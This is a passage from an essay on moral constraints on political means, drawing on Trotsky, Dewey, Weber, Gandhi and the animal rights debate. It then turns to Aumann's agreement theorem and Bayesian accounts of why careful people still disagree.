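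The ministers agree about the end, the facts, and even which action would serve the end best. But the second minister accepts a moral constraint, a rule against using a certain means even when it would serve a good end. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, define constraints as moral restrictions that may require a person not to do as much good as possible. They exclude restrictions that come from special relationships, such as a parent's duties to a child. Some constraints are absolute, such as the traditional Catholic rule against ever killing an innocent person on purpose. But some philosophers think that a constraint always matters but may give way, especially if breaking it is the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

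The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates constraints with a case called Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and giving them his organs. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, seems committed to saying that the surgeon should do so if the killing would have no other important consequences. Someone can reject this conclusion and still agree that five deaths are worse than one.

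Constraints can also depend on whether a harm is a means or a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic theology, holds that one may never intend certain evils, even as a means to something good, but may sometimes accept them as foreseen results. The wage rise causes 30 workers to lose their jobs as a side effect. Suppose the government could get the same rise through Parliament by secretly having 30 workers sacked, so that public anger at employers carried the vote, and that nobody else would then lose a job. Either way, 970 workers gain and 30 lose. Someone who looks only at those gains and losses has no reason to prefer either plan, while someone who extends the doctrine to people's livelihoods will reject the second and may accept the first.

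It is clearer to treat disagreement about constraints as a kind of its own. If a disagreement about ends is any disagreement that would survive agreement on all the facts, then the two ministers disagree about ends, which is an odd thing to say of two people who want the same result. Disagreement about constraints is a problem for Friedman's thesis. He inferred that because people want the same results, evidence could in principle settle their differences over policy. That inference works only if nobody objects to the policy for reasons other than its results.

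### Counting the means as one more outcome

A consequentialist can reply that the second minister does not need a special rule. She can count a government's lying as a bad thing, along with everything else. Suppose she would give up 800 dollars an hour of the workers' earnings to avoid the lie. The rise brings in only 670, so she refuses. On this view, the ministers differ only in how much weight they give to honesty.

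Some people do think this way, and larger numbers would show whether she is one of them. If the rise covered 10,000 workers, it would bring in 6,700 dollars an hour, far more than 800. If she would now publish the forecast, the lie was probably only a cost to her. If she would refuse however many workers stood to gain, no finite cost describes her view. (Someone whose constraint gives way to catastrophe is harder to classify, since she too will publish at some point.)

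Now suppose that if she does not publish the false forecast, her colleagues will publish three others that are just as false. If government lies are simply bad outcomes, their badness gives her a reason to publish, because one lie is better than three. A person who accepts the constraint against lying still refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people who count violations of rights among the bad outcomes, a view that Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". They remain consequentialists, because they want as few violations as possible. On the most familiar alternative view, each person should obey the rule even when breaking it would lead to fewer violations overall.

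The consequentialist could let the badness of a lie depend on who tells it, so that for the minister her own lie is worse than three by other people. Her calculation will then agree with the constraint. But this view abandons the idea, which consequentialists generally hold, that a good state of affairs gives everybody the same reason to bring it about. It also has the awkward result that two ministers who both refuse to lie have different ends, since each ranks his or her own lie as the worst. The calculation needs a further adjustment if the minister could prevent three future lies of her own by telling one today.

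Bruns (2021) describes two puzzles for anyone who accepts moral constraints on the means people may use. If killing is so bad, it seems irrational to refuse to kill one person when doing so would prevent more killings. A defender therefore has to base the constraint on some value that people cannot promote by minimising harm. But when many people face a severe harm, it seems wrong to care about anything except reducing it. Bruns answers that people's moral standing takes priority over what might happen to them. If surgeons were allowed to kill one patient to save five, all six would have the standing of people whom others may use for spare parts. A consequentialist will reply that protecting this standing does little to help the five who die.

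### The guarantee test

People who object to a policy often say both that it is wrong and that it won't work. We can find out which objection matters to them by asking whether they would still object if the policy were guaranteed to work. Suppose a minister refuses to win a vote by publishing a misleading forecast. Her objection is moral if she would still refuse when she was sure of success; otherwise, she was worried about being caught or losing the vote.

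The guarantee has to cover everything she thinks might follow from the lie, and she has to be willing to suppose that it holds. She may accept that the lie will win the vote but fear that it will teach officials to lie about other things, and that fear is also a belief about consequences. The test does not distinguish a constraint against lying from a very strong reason against it that could be outweighed. For that we need the larger numbers and the three other lies.

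The test can also misclassify people who follow rules because of the results the rules produce. The minister might refuse ever to lie because she has noticed that officials who allow themselves exceptions misjudge when to make them. In practice she behaves like someone who accepts a constraint, since nobody gives her a real guarantee. But evidence that officials judge exceptions well could change her mind about the rule.

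### Trotsky and Dewey in 1938

In 1937 John Dewey headed a commission that cleared Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary, of the charges that Stalin's government had made against him in the Moscow trials. The following year the two men disagreed in print, in the magazine *The New International*, over whether the end justifies the means. Trotsky's *Their Morals and Ours* (1938) argues as follows:

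1. Only its end can justify a means.
2. The end needs justifying too, and it is justified if it leads to more human power over nature and to the abolition of some people's power over others.
3. So whatever really leads to the liberation of mankind is permissible.
4. Only revolution can achieve that liberation.
5. Rules of conduct follow from the laws of social development, above all the law of class struggle.
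6. So the permissible means are those that unite the revolutionary working class and strengthen its courage and its hostility to oppression.

Trotsky ruled out many means, including any that set some workers against others or replace their faith in themselves with worship of leaders. He called deceiving the masses the greatest of crimes. He rejected such means because he thought they could not free the workers, rather than on independent moral grounds. He treated assassination the same way. He sympathised with terrorists who fought national oppression, but objected that individual terror cannot take the place of a mass movement. That objection would not apply if assassination were certain to work, and he wrote that blowing up General Franco and his staff in a civil war would be entirely expedient.

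Some of Trotsky's critics did accept a constraint on means. *Neuer Weg*, a small paper run by German émigrés, called it barbarism to hold innocent relatives hostage, whether Stalin did it or Trotsky, who had introduced a hostage decree in 1919. Trotsky replied that the decree was necessary and that only the struggle could justify it. He also argued that anyone who accepts victory over Franco as the end must accept civil war, with all its horrors, as the means. But this assumes that the end can justify any means it requires. Someone who accepts a constraint may want Franco beaten, believe that only atrocities will beat him, and still refuse to commit them.

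Dewey's reply, *Means and Ends* (1938), accepted the first three premises. Dewey rejected appeals to conscience, a moral sense or eternal truths as firmly as Trotsky did, and held that only the consequences of a means can justify it. He added that non-Marxists might accept Trotsky's end.

Dewey disputed the fifth premise. He distinguished the consequences that people actually bring about from the end in view that guides them. He thought the saying that the end justifies the means has a bad name because people use the end in view as the justification. They are sincerely convinced that their means will lead to it, so they stop checking what the means produce. Someone who accepts the third premise ought to compare every promising means without deciding in advance which is best. Trotsky instead deduced class struggle from a law of history, which excused him from examining its results.

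Dewey argued that Trotsky could not deduce the right means from a law of history, even if the law were true. If such a law determines the means, it also determines the actual consequences, and nothing guarantees that those will be the liberation of mankind. People can also carry on a class struggle in many ways, and can choose sensibly among them only by looking at what each would lead to. Dewey compared Trotsky to a doctor who deduces the only route to health from a law of biology and then investigates no further. He did not rule out class struggle, but he wanted someone to show that it works.

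Trotsky meant to answer but was too busy with other work. The American Marxist George Novack replied much later, in *Liberal Morality* (1965), that the law of class struggle is itself a generalisation from history, and that ancient Greek writers had already described such conflicts. He also argued that people need not treat every decision as an experiment. A lathe operator knows without trying it that a wooden peg won't cut steel, and an experienced union knows how an employer will respond to a wage claim.

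Novack answers the charge that the law has no basis in evidence, but Dewey's other objection stands. Evidence that classes have always fought does not show that fighting frees anyone, and neither does evidence that strikes raise wages. We know what works with pegs and steel because many people have tried it. Nobody at the time had seen mankind liberated, and by Trotsky's own account the Russian revolution had given way to the rule of a new aristocracy. Novack also attributes to Dewey the view that cooperation between people of good will in all classes would do better than class struggle, and that view needs evidence just as much.

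New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* observes that Dewey's main objection was about Trotsky's unjustified choice of class struggle as the principal means, not about means and ends as such. Although both men wrote about morality, their dispute was an ordinary disagreement about means between people who shared an end and accepted no constraint on how to pursue it.

### Weber's two ethics

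Two decades earlier, soon after the First World War, the sociologist Max Weber had spoken to students in Munich about people who could not be reached by evidence of this kind. Weber's *Politics as Vocation* (1919) distinguishes two ways of acting ethically. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility accounts for the foreseeable results of what he does, and allows for the fact that other people are often foolish or selfish. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what he believes is right and, in religious terms, leaves the results to God. (The English translation calls this an "ethic of ultimate ends", which is confusing, because its followers are the ones who don't judge an act by what it achieves.)

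Weber's example was a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Proof that his action will strengthen reaction and increase the oppression of his own class makes no impression on him. If things turn out badly, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. He feels responsible only for keeping alive the flame of protest. He would support the action even if it were certain to fail, so predicting its results cannot change his mind.

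Accepting a constraint on means is different from holding an ethic of conviction. The syndicalist, who holds such an ethic, has stopped asking what any means will achieve. The minister who refuses to lie has ruled out one means, but she can still answer for the foreseeable results of her refusal and look for the honest campaign most likely to win the vote.

Weber thought that an ethic of conviction would logically require people to reject every morally dangerous means, but that few of them manage it. People who have just preached love against violence suddenly call for one last violent deed to end all violence. He did not find easy answers in an ethic of responsibility either, because he thought no ethics can settle when, or how far, a good end justifies a dangerous means. During the war, the revolutionary socialists of the Zimmerwald faction preferred several more years of fighting followed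 by a revolution to immediate peace without one. Yet any trained socialist would have admitted that this revolution could produce only a capitalist economy without its feudal remnants. Weber remarked that even a convinced socialist might reject an end that demanded such means. Such a socialist might accept no constraint on means and still judge that the harm of more war outweighed the gain.

Max Weber admired the person who takes full responsibility for consequences and at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." For that reason he called the ethic of conviction and the ethic of responsibility supplements to each other. He gave no rule for deciding when a person has reached that point.

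Max Weber's colleague F. W. Förster held that only good comes from good and only evil from evil, a view much like one Gandhi had already put forward. If it were true, nobody would have to choose between using moral means and getting a good result. Weber answered that all of world history contradicts it.

### Gandhi's seed and tree

Gandhi's *Hind Swaraj*, written in 1909, is a dialogue between an impatient Reader and an Editor who speaks for Gandhi. The Reader wants to drive the British out of India by assassinating a few Englishmen and then fighting a guerrilla war. He says the English won their own rights by force, so it shouldn't matter what means Indians use. The Editor replies that the means are like a seed and the end like a tree, and that by using the same means as the English, Indians can only get what the English got.

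Gandhi's argument about means may be a claim about cause and effect. He argues that people keep what they win through fear only while the fear lasts. As an example, he says the British weakened a proclamation issued after the revolt of 1857 once peace returned. In his story about a robber, if you raise an armed party against him, he gathers his friends and begins to prey on your neighbours, but he repents and returns your things if you leave your doors open and treat him as an ignorant brother. Gandhi admits that not every robber would do so, but says that love is stronger than arms in most cases, "if not, indeed, in all".

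Evidence can test such claims. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compares major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and finds that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. This supports Gandhi, though violent campaigns may have failed more often because people take up arms mainly where the government is already least likely to give way. It also counts against Förster's rule, because a quarter of the violent campaigns succeeded. These figures don't measure whether the victories lasted or led to a freer country, which is closer to what Gandhi cared about.

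In Gandhi's best-known example, I can fight you for your watch, buy it or plead for it, and it will accordingly be stolen property, my own property or a gift. I have the watch in every case, but my right to it differs. If my end is to own the watch honestly, theft cannot achieve it, because acquiring it honestly is part of the end. The same may be true of *swaraj*, or self-rule. Levine, in *Gandhi versus Jinnah on means and ends*, quotes Gandhi's warning that "violent means will give violent swaraj". That may be a testable prediction about the government that violence would produce. It may also specify the end, so that independence won by killing would not be *swaraj* whatever it led to, and that claim cannot be tested.

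On the moral reading, assassination would be wrong even if it were certain to produce a free and peaceful India. The Editor makes this kind of objection when he asks whether the Reader does not tremble at the thought of freeing India by assassination, and calls killing others a cowardly idea. Gandhi also argues that a person who resists by accepting suffering, and turns out to be wrong, has made nobody else suffer for the mistake. This argument depends on the possibility that the resister's cause is unjust.

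Scholars disagree about whether the intrinsic or the consequentialist reading of Gandhi matters more. Iyer, in *Means and Ends in Gandhian Politics*, complains that political thinkers have cared more about consequences than about consistently applying standards of intrinsic value. Mantena (2012), in *Another Realism*, argues that Gandhi's nonviolence rests on a realistic, consequentialist analysis of politics, in which conflict is always likely. Levine, drawing on her work, suggests that people cannot see justice far beyond their present circumstances and are prone to destructive impulses, so they should choose forms of politics that channel those impulses well. On this view, much of what looks like a constraint in Gandhi is a judgement about human nature.

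Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* defends his methods to people who professed to share his goals. *Competing Theories of Nonviolent Politics* (Mantena, 2023) rejects the usual distinction between strategic and principled nonviolence. King and Gandhi both made self-discipline and suffering part of their strategy. Mantena may be right about the two leaders, but the distinction still matters for their followers. After a nonviolent campaign fails, someone who joined because they expected nonviolence to work has a reason to consider taking up arms, while someone who thinks killing is wrong does not.

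### Welfare reform or abolition

Animal advocates have argued for decades over whether to campaign for better treatment of farmed animals or only for an end to their use. The American law professor Gary Francione and the British political theorist Robert Garner set out the two positions in *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010). Francione wants to abolish all use of animals as resources and opposes campaigns for more humane farming and slaughter. Garner thinks the traditional ethic of animal welfare is philosophically flawed, but defends welfare reforms as a step towards animal rights.

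Their dispute contains several kinds of claim, which an invented example can separate. Suppose that animal farming will end in 40 years without reform, and that a ban on cages would keep the animals' yearly suffering a fifth lower until farming ends. Suppose also that the ban would delay abolition by d years because shoppers would feel better about eating eggs and meat. If the number of animals stays the same and one unit is a year's suffering without the ban, total suffering is 40 units without the ban and 0.8 × (40 + d) with it. These are equal when d is 10. Two people who both want as little suffering as possible will therefore disagree about the ban if one expects a delay of more than ten years and the other expects a shorter one.

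Many of Francione's claims are factual in this way. He argues that because animals are legally property, laws requiring humane treatment will generally fail to protect them, and he thinks such reforms reassure the public about eating animals. Garner's view that reforms lead towards animal rights is also a factual claim. If Garner is right, d may even be negative.

They also interpret animal rights differently. Garner's main aim is to eliminate suffering, while Francione holds that using animals is unjustified even when they suffer little. Someone who shares Francione's view may count the years in which people go on using animals: 40 without the ban and 40 + d with it. If the delay d is five years, total suffering falls from 40 units to 36, but the years of use rise from 40 to 45. Garner's supporters can then call the ban a success and Francione's supporters can call it a failure, even if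 they agree on all the facts.

Finally, an abolitionist may grant that a hen with more room suffers less, but think it wrong to ask for better-regulated injustice. Francione compares asking for humane animal farming to asking for humane slavery. The guarantee test is to suppose that the cage ban would certainly bring abolition forward by five years, reducing both suffering and the years of use. An abolitionist who would then support the ban was objecting to its expected effects, while one who would still refuse to campaign for it accepts a moral constraint on means.

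An abolitionist who makes all of these claims can give up one without changing sides, which helps explain why the argument has lasted so long. Even the factual part is hard to settle. Researchers can measure what a cage ban does to hens, and perhaps to egg sales, but no country has abolished animal farming, so nobody has observed which route leads to abolition.

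## The theorem that rational people cannot agree to disagree

Friedman expected evidence to bring together people who share an end. A theorem from 1976 suggests that some people can agree without showing each other their evidence. If they start from the same beliefs, they only have to keep telling each other their conclusions and taking account of what they hear. If the optimist and the pessimist met the theorem's conditions, they could not stay divided over job losses.

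### Ann, Bob and four possible states

Suppose Ann and Bob advise a government on a policy. They agree that the economy is in one of four equally likely states, and that the policy works in states 1 and 4 but fails in states 2 and 3. These probabilities are their common prior, meaning the probabilities they share before seeing further evidence. Ann then privately learns whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and Bob privately learns only whether it is state 4. Each knows which states the other can tell apart. The true state is 1, so Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, and Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3. They take turns saying how likely the policy is to work.

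1. Ann says 1/2. She would have said the same if her data had pointed to 3 or 4, so Bob learns nothing.
2. Bob says 1/3. In state 4 he would have said 1, so both of them can now openly rule out state 4.
3. Ann says 1/2 again. If her data had pointed to 3 or 4, Bob's answer would have left her with 3, and she would have said 0. Bob therefore learns that the state is 1 or 2.
4. Bob moves to 1/2.

Neither has mentioned any evidence, yet Bob now knows as much as Ann does.

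Even before they spoke, each knew the other's figure. Ann knew that Bob's was 1/3, since it would be 1/3 in both state 1 and state 2, and Bob knew that Ann's was 1/2, since it would be 1/2 in every state. But Bob didn't know that Ann knew his figure. For all he could tell, the state was 3, in which case Ann could not have ruled out state 4, where he would have been certain of success. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Ann already knew Bob's figure, but it became common knowledge only when he told her.

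### The theorem and its proof

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now give to an event, such as the policy working, are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal.

Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, gives a short proof. Let C be the smallest set of states that the two people commonly know to contain the true one. Ann's data divide C into groups of states that she cannot tell apart. Her probability for E is common knowledge, so it must be p in every group. The probability of E given C is an average of her probabilities for the groups, so it is also p. The same argument with Bob's data shows that the probability of E given C is q. Ann and Bob share a prior, so they have the same probability for E given C, and p must equal q.

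At the start of Ann and Bob's conversation, C contains all four states. Ann's figure is 1/2 throughout. Bob's is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth, which also averages 1/2. The averages always match, so Bob can differ from Ann only if his figure varies across C. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004) points out that the two people need not know each other's exact figures. If it is common knowledge that Ann's figure is at least as high as Bob's, the figures must be equal, because the averages would differ if hers were sometimes higher and never lower. This condition is closer to politics, where few people know a minister's exact forecast but everyone knows which side is more hopeful.

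Rational people can agree and still be wrong. Bonanno describes two scientists who both start out 75% confident in a hypothesis that is in fact false. They run different experiments and exchange estimates by email. The first scientist's estimate rises to 86% and then falls to 78%, while the second's falls to 71%, rises to 88%, and then falls to 78%. Both have updated perfectly, yet they end up slightly further from the truth than they began.

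People can also agree without having pooled what they know. In an example from *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz 2014), Ann and Bob each see one of two fair coins and estimate the probability that exactly one landed heads. Both keep answering 1/2, although they could settle the question by showing each other their coins. But *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 1982) shows that such cases are rare. Bob learned nothing from Ann's first answer only because she would have said 1/2 whether her coin showed heads or tails. If the four outcomes of the two coins had slightly different probabilities, Bob could usually have worked out from her answer what she saw.

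### People who want the same thing must vote the same way

Governments need decisions more than probabilities. *Agreeing on decisions* (Tarbush, 2013) sets out a version of the theorem for actions, which Michael Bacharach proved. It assumes that people are like-minded, meaning that they would choose the same action if they had the same information. It also assumes that they obey the sure-thing principle: if a person would choose the same action whichever of several mutually exclusive things they learned, they would also choose it knowing only that one of those things is true. If the choices of such people are common knowledge among them, they must all choose the same action.

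Leaving ties aside, two people satisfy both assumptions if they share an end and a prior and follow the ordinary formula for expected value. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the policy if its chance of working is above 45%. Ann votes for it and Bob votes against. In a second vote, Ann votes for it again and Bob changes sides, after making the same inference as before from the votes alone.

Bob can make this inference because he knows what Ann wants. If he suspected that she also liked the policy for some other reason, such as the money it would bring to her town, he would expect her to support it even in state 3, and he would learn nothing from her second vote. People can treat opposition as evidence about means only if they know that their opponents share their ends. If they doubt it, they may be quite rational to ignore how the other side votes.

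The sure-thing principle also excludes some people who might otherwise seem rational. Suppose Ann and Bob both follow Buchak's rule and, like the official discussed earlier, square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. One policy certainly saves 100 lives. The other is equally likely to be of a type that certainly saves 101 or a type that has an even chance of saving 410 and otherwise saves nobody. Ann knows which type it is and Bob doesn't. Ann prefers the uncertain policy either way, because 101 and 0.25 × 410 = 102.5 are both more than 100. To Bob it offers a 1/4 chance of saving nobody, a 1/2 chance of saving 101 and a 1/4 chance of saving 410. By his rule that is worth (3/4)² × 101 + (1/4)² × 309, or about 76, so he prefers the certain 100. He knows that Ann is better informed and would disagree with him whatever she had found out, but his rule still gives him no reason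 to change his mind. They agree to disagree even though they share a prior, an end and an attitude to risk. Defenders of the ordinary formula can reasonably count this against Buchak's rule.

Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum raised a different objection, that Bacharach's version requires Ann's decision rule to cover information she could never have, such as exactly what Bob knows. Tarbush answers by adding imagined states in which she would have that information, and proves a new version of the theorem.

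Votes carry less information than probabilities, so people can agree on an action while using little of what they know. Mossel and Tamuz imagine a senate of 100 people, each with a clue that is right two times in three. The senators pool their clues and announce a choice. Everyone outside the senate also has one such clue, but it is always rational for them to follow the senate, so a million people can agree on the basis of 100 clues.

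### How much conversation it takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the exchange must end in agreement if each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms. Each statement either rules out some state for the listener or changes nothing. Because there are finitely many states, statements must eventually stop ruling any out. Both figures are then common knowledge, and the theorem applies.

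Two rational people can repeat two different figures for any finite number of rounds before one of them gives way. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) show in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as nobody contradicts a person who has claimed certainty. In one of their examples, two people take turns saying 1/4, twice each, and then both move to 3/4.

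Exact agreement may therefore take a long time. Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long it takes two people to come close. If they share a prior and take turns stating their estimates, they will be within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. To be within 25 percentage points with a probability of 3/4, they need at most 64. To be within 5 points with a probability of 95%, they may need 8,000. The bound does not depend on how much either of them knows.

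The proof tracks the average, over all possible states, of the square of a person's estimate. This average rises as people learn, because their estimates move away from the middle and towards 0 or 1. While the two people's estimates are still likely to differ by more than ε, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Aaronson also shows that people don't need to state exact figures. They can say whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an outsider who has heard the whole conversation, although the proof's upper limit on the number of messages is then much higher.

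This result needs two qualifications. The probability of success is calculated from the shared prior, so two people whose shared prior is badly mistaken may take much longer than they expect. The calculations are also far beyond anyone's ability, and Aaronson's method for approximating them is not yet practical. But if people disagreed only because reaching agreement takes a long conversation, we would expect two colleagues who have talked about the minimum wage for ten years to be close to agreement, and often they are not.

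### The premises in a real debate

Common knowledge is rare in politics. Most voters never hear each other's estimates, and they know little about what evidence others have seen. Yet Cowen and Hanson note that a weaker condition gives nearly the same result. If each person is highly confident, though not certain, that they both know each other's opinions, the gap between those opinions must be small, and it shrinks as the confidence grows. Two ministers who have served in the same cabinet for years probably meet this weaker condition.

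The assumption of honest reporting is a more serious difficulty. Members of a party often have to support its policy whatever they believe, and an opposition may gain by rejecting a plan it privately thinks will work. Bob learned from Ann's second answer only because she would have given a different one in state 3. A spokesman who would say the same thing in every state gives no information. The theorem therefore has little bearing on televised debates and more on private conversations between people who have nothing to gain by misleading each other.

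Correct updating is hard even for honest people, because Bob has to learn from what Ann does not say. Geanakoplos shows that the theorem still holds when people make some kinds of errors in processing information, and Samet extends it to people who are unaware of their own ignorance. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov 2012) reports an experiment in which subjects had enough information to reach agreement, but still disagreed when everyone knew about the disagreement. They discounted information they got through other people's actions, but not information they saw directly.

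Such discounting can be reasonable. Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability s that Ann is not listening and would repeat 1/2 whatever he said. If the state is 1 or 2, she will certainly repeat it, and if it is 3, she will repeat it with probability s. When he hears her second answer, he should therefore move to 1/(2 + s), which is 2/5 if s is 1/2. Even if Ann was in fact listening and reasoned perfectly, she stays at 1/2 and Bob stays at 2/5, and nothing either of them says about their estimates will bring them closer. If s is above about 22%, Bob stays below 45% and goes on voting against the policy. Ann can still persuade him by showing him her data, because then he no longer has to trust her reasoning. This is a good argument for the ordinary practice of exchanging evidence rather than conclusions.

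Besides a common prior, the proof needs several things to be common knowledge: which prior the people share, that they update on it correctly, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that natural ways of weakening any one of these common-knowledge assumptions allow people to agree to disagree, even when they do share a prior, update correctly and have learned only truths.

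### Whether rational people must share a prior

The dispute over common priors is harder to settle because it concerns what rationality is. Lederman quotes Stephen Morris (1995) on what Morris calls perhaps the most compelling argument against assuming a common prior. The argument is that if everyone had the same prior, people could never publicly disagree, even if they began with different information. But people who seem rational publicly disagree all the time, so the assumption must miss something important about the world.

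This is a good argument against using the assumption of a common prior to describe people, but it does not show that their different priors are rational, since people who seem rational may be mistaken. Lederman adds that even the descriptive conclusion is hasty, because public disagreement could also come from a failure of the theorem's other conditions. Scientists who trained together, for example, may share a prior about their own field and still publicly disagree.

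Defenders of common priors ask what could have made two rational people's priors differ. If the pessimist expects heavy job losses because of the economics he studied at university, his prior is a conclusion from earlier evidence, which he and the optimist can examine. Whatever influence he names, we can ask what he believed before it. Aaronson, following Cowen and Hanson, takes this back to conception, where the only difference left is genetic. It is hard to feel confident in an opinion if you think you would hold the opposite one with other genes. Robin Hanson also argues that people should have a "pre-prior", a set of probabilities over the priors they might have been born with, which gives them no reason to favour their own.

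Aaronson nevertheless rejects the common prior, even as an idealisation. To some extent, Sunday school teachers give children a prior over all possible religions, rather than helping them update one that everyone shares. A prior shared by every rational being would have to be the same for humans and extraterrestrials, so neither our genes nor the physical world could determine it. Aaronson suggests that a person's prior is part of what makes him who he is. Shakespeare's Caesar, for example, thinks he is unlikely to be killed because if he thought otherwise he would not be Caesar. On the pre-prior, Aaronson replies that Alice can work out what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without having any reason to believe it.

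Aaronson denies that there must be exactly one rational prior, but he does not conclude that every prior is rational, since the word would then mean nothing. This seems right for questions on which experience provides little evidence. It is less convincing about the effect of a wage rise on jobs, where the optimist would look foolish if he defended a forecast of 3% by saying that he would not be himself if he expected 15%. The closer a dispute is to an ordinary question of cause and effect, the more a person owes others some explanation of where his prior came from.

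### Whether persistent disagreement is dishonest

Cowen and Hanson draw a harsher conclusion from the theorem. They ask whether people live up to the standards they apply to others, which lets them avoid the question of which priors are rational. They call a disagreement honest if each person respects the other's abilities and believes that each stated opinion is its holder's best estimate of the truth. They tentatively conclude that most disagreements are not honest. In their view, people have priors that favor their own reasoning over other people's, disapprove of such priors in anyone else, and fail to notice the inconsistency because they deceive themselves.

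In their example, John and Mary both see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. If Mary wants the truth, she has no reason to give her own impression more weight just because it is hers. She may do so if she has better eyesight, but then John should give her impression more weight too. They should also pool what they know about who has the better eyesight. The same applies to two ministers when one claims to understand the labour market better.

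Their evidence is partly about how people see themselves. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they did their job better than their average colleague. Aaronson notes that this is possible if a few professors are very bad, but presumably as many would have said they were better than the median. The rest is about how conversations go. If John says the car is six years old and Mary then says three, she can usually predict that his next answer will be above three. If both were rational and had a common prior, she should not be able to make such a prediction publicly. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks useful quantum computers have a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice thinks the chance is 90%. Once she has told him so, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, not to 10 or 15% out of politeness.

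The word "publicly" is essential, although Aaronson leaves it out. In the four-state example, Ann can foresee that Bob will answer her first estimate of 1/2 with 1/3. But if she said so aloud, she would reveal that the state was 1 or 2, and he would answer 1/2 instead. In real arguments, people announce that their opponents won't budge, and they turn out to be right.

*Agreeing to disagree politically* applies the charge to policy, arguing that when people disagree about facts substantially, persistently and predictably, at least one of them must be giving too much weight to his own judgement. This follows if they share a prior. If they don't, each may be giving his judgement the weight his prior supports, and the question is again whether that prior is defensible.

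Someone accused of dishonesty can also reply that he doubts his opponent is listening, as Bob doubted Ann, and he may have good reason to if the opponent belongs to a party that punishes dissent. He can also point out, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis did, that no finite record of a conversation proves either side irrational unless one of them contradicted a claim of certainty. A long record across many subjects is harder to explain away. A minister who has disagreed with equally able colleagues on fifty factual questions, and always ended up closer to her own first opinion than to theirs, would need to have been the better judge nearly every time to justify this. If events then proved her right on only half of the questions, she could not honestly keep claiming to be the better judge.

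## Why careful people still read the same evidence differently

Aumann's theorem applies to people who start from the same probabilities and agree on how to read what they learn. The optimist and the pessimist may differ on both. Suppose they still judge the wage rise by total earnings alone, and both expect job losses of either 3% or 15%. The optimist puts the odds of small losses at 4 to 1, or 80%, and the pessimist puts them at 1 to 4, or 20%.

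### One study, two readings

Then a study of a similar rise elsewhere finds that few people lost their jobs. How far this should move someone depends on how likely such a study would be if losses were small, compared with how likely it would be if they were large. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule is then a multiplication:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

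Suppose both think the study's result is four times as likely if losses are small as if they are large. The optimist's odds that losses are small go to 16 to 1, or 94%, and the pessimist's go to 1 to 1, or 50%. The study has brought their views closer, and the pessimist now supports the rise because he is just above his threshold of 49%. Three more studies like this one would take them to 1,024 to 1 and 64 to 1, both above 98%.

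Suppose the pessimist suspects that campaign groups commission many studies and publish only the ones that find small job losses. If they did this equally often whether losses were small or large, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the study would not change his odds. But he also thinks they are keenest to publish when real job losses are damaging the policy's reputation. He therefore judges the study half as likely to appear if losses are small as if they are large, and his odds that losses are small fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%. The optimist takes the study at face value, and his odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. They were 60 percentage points apart before reading the study and are 83 points apart afterwards, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake or ignored any evidence.

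*The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* points out that it is not wrong for earlier opinions to play some part in how people take in evidence, so the pessimist is not necessarily biased. It is hard to say when earlier opinions play too large a part, but one check is to ask whether he would be equally suspicious of an employers' federation that published a study finding large losses. If not, his suspicion may be a motivated belief. If so, he and the optimist have a factual disagreement about how studies get into print, and they could look into it by finding out which studies the campaign groups paid for and never published.

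Two people can split this way only if they disagree about the likelihood ratio. If they agree on it, they multiply their odds by the same number, so their confidence that losses are small rises or falls together. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, reports a proof that the same holds for any question whose possible answers lie on a single scale, but shows that it fails when people have several questions in mind.

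In Danenberg's example, two people wonder whether the liberal or the conservative policy is better on the economy, and which is better on immigration. The liberal gives a probability of 3/8 to the liberal policy being better on both, 1/8 to the conservative policy being better on both, and 1/4 to each mixed answer, so she is 5/8 confident in the liberal policy on each question. The conservative swaps the 3/8 and the 1/8. Both then learn that the same side is right on both questions, but not which side. They agree that this evidence rules out the mixed answers, but it leaves the liberal 3/4 confident in the liberal policy on each question and the conservative 3/4 confident in the conservative policy.

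Both people still now think it more likely than before that the liberal policy is right on both questions, and also more likely that the conservative policy is right on both. Danenberg proves that rational learners who agree on how to read the evidence cannot, in the long run, end up further apart on both the separate questions and such combinations. Surveys usually cover one question at a time, so a widening gap in the answers does not prove that anyone has reasoned badly.

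### What endless shared evidence would do

The main reason to expect people to agree eventually is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Roughly as *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) states it, two people's beliefs about future events will converge, even if they start with different priors, provided that both update by Bayes' rule, neither is dogmatic, and both see the same complete and infinite sequence of evidence.

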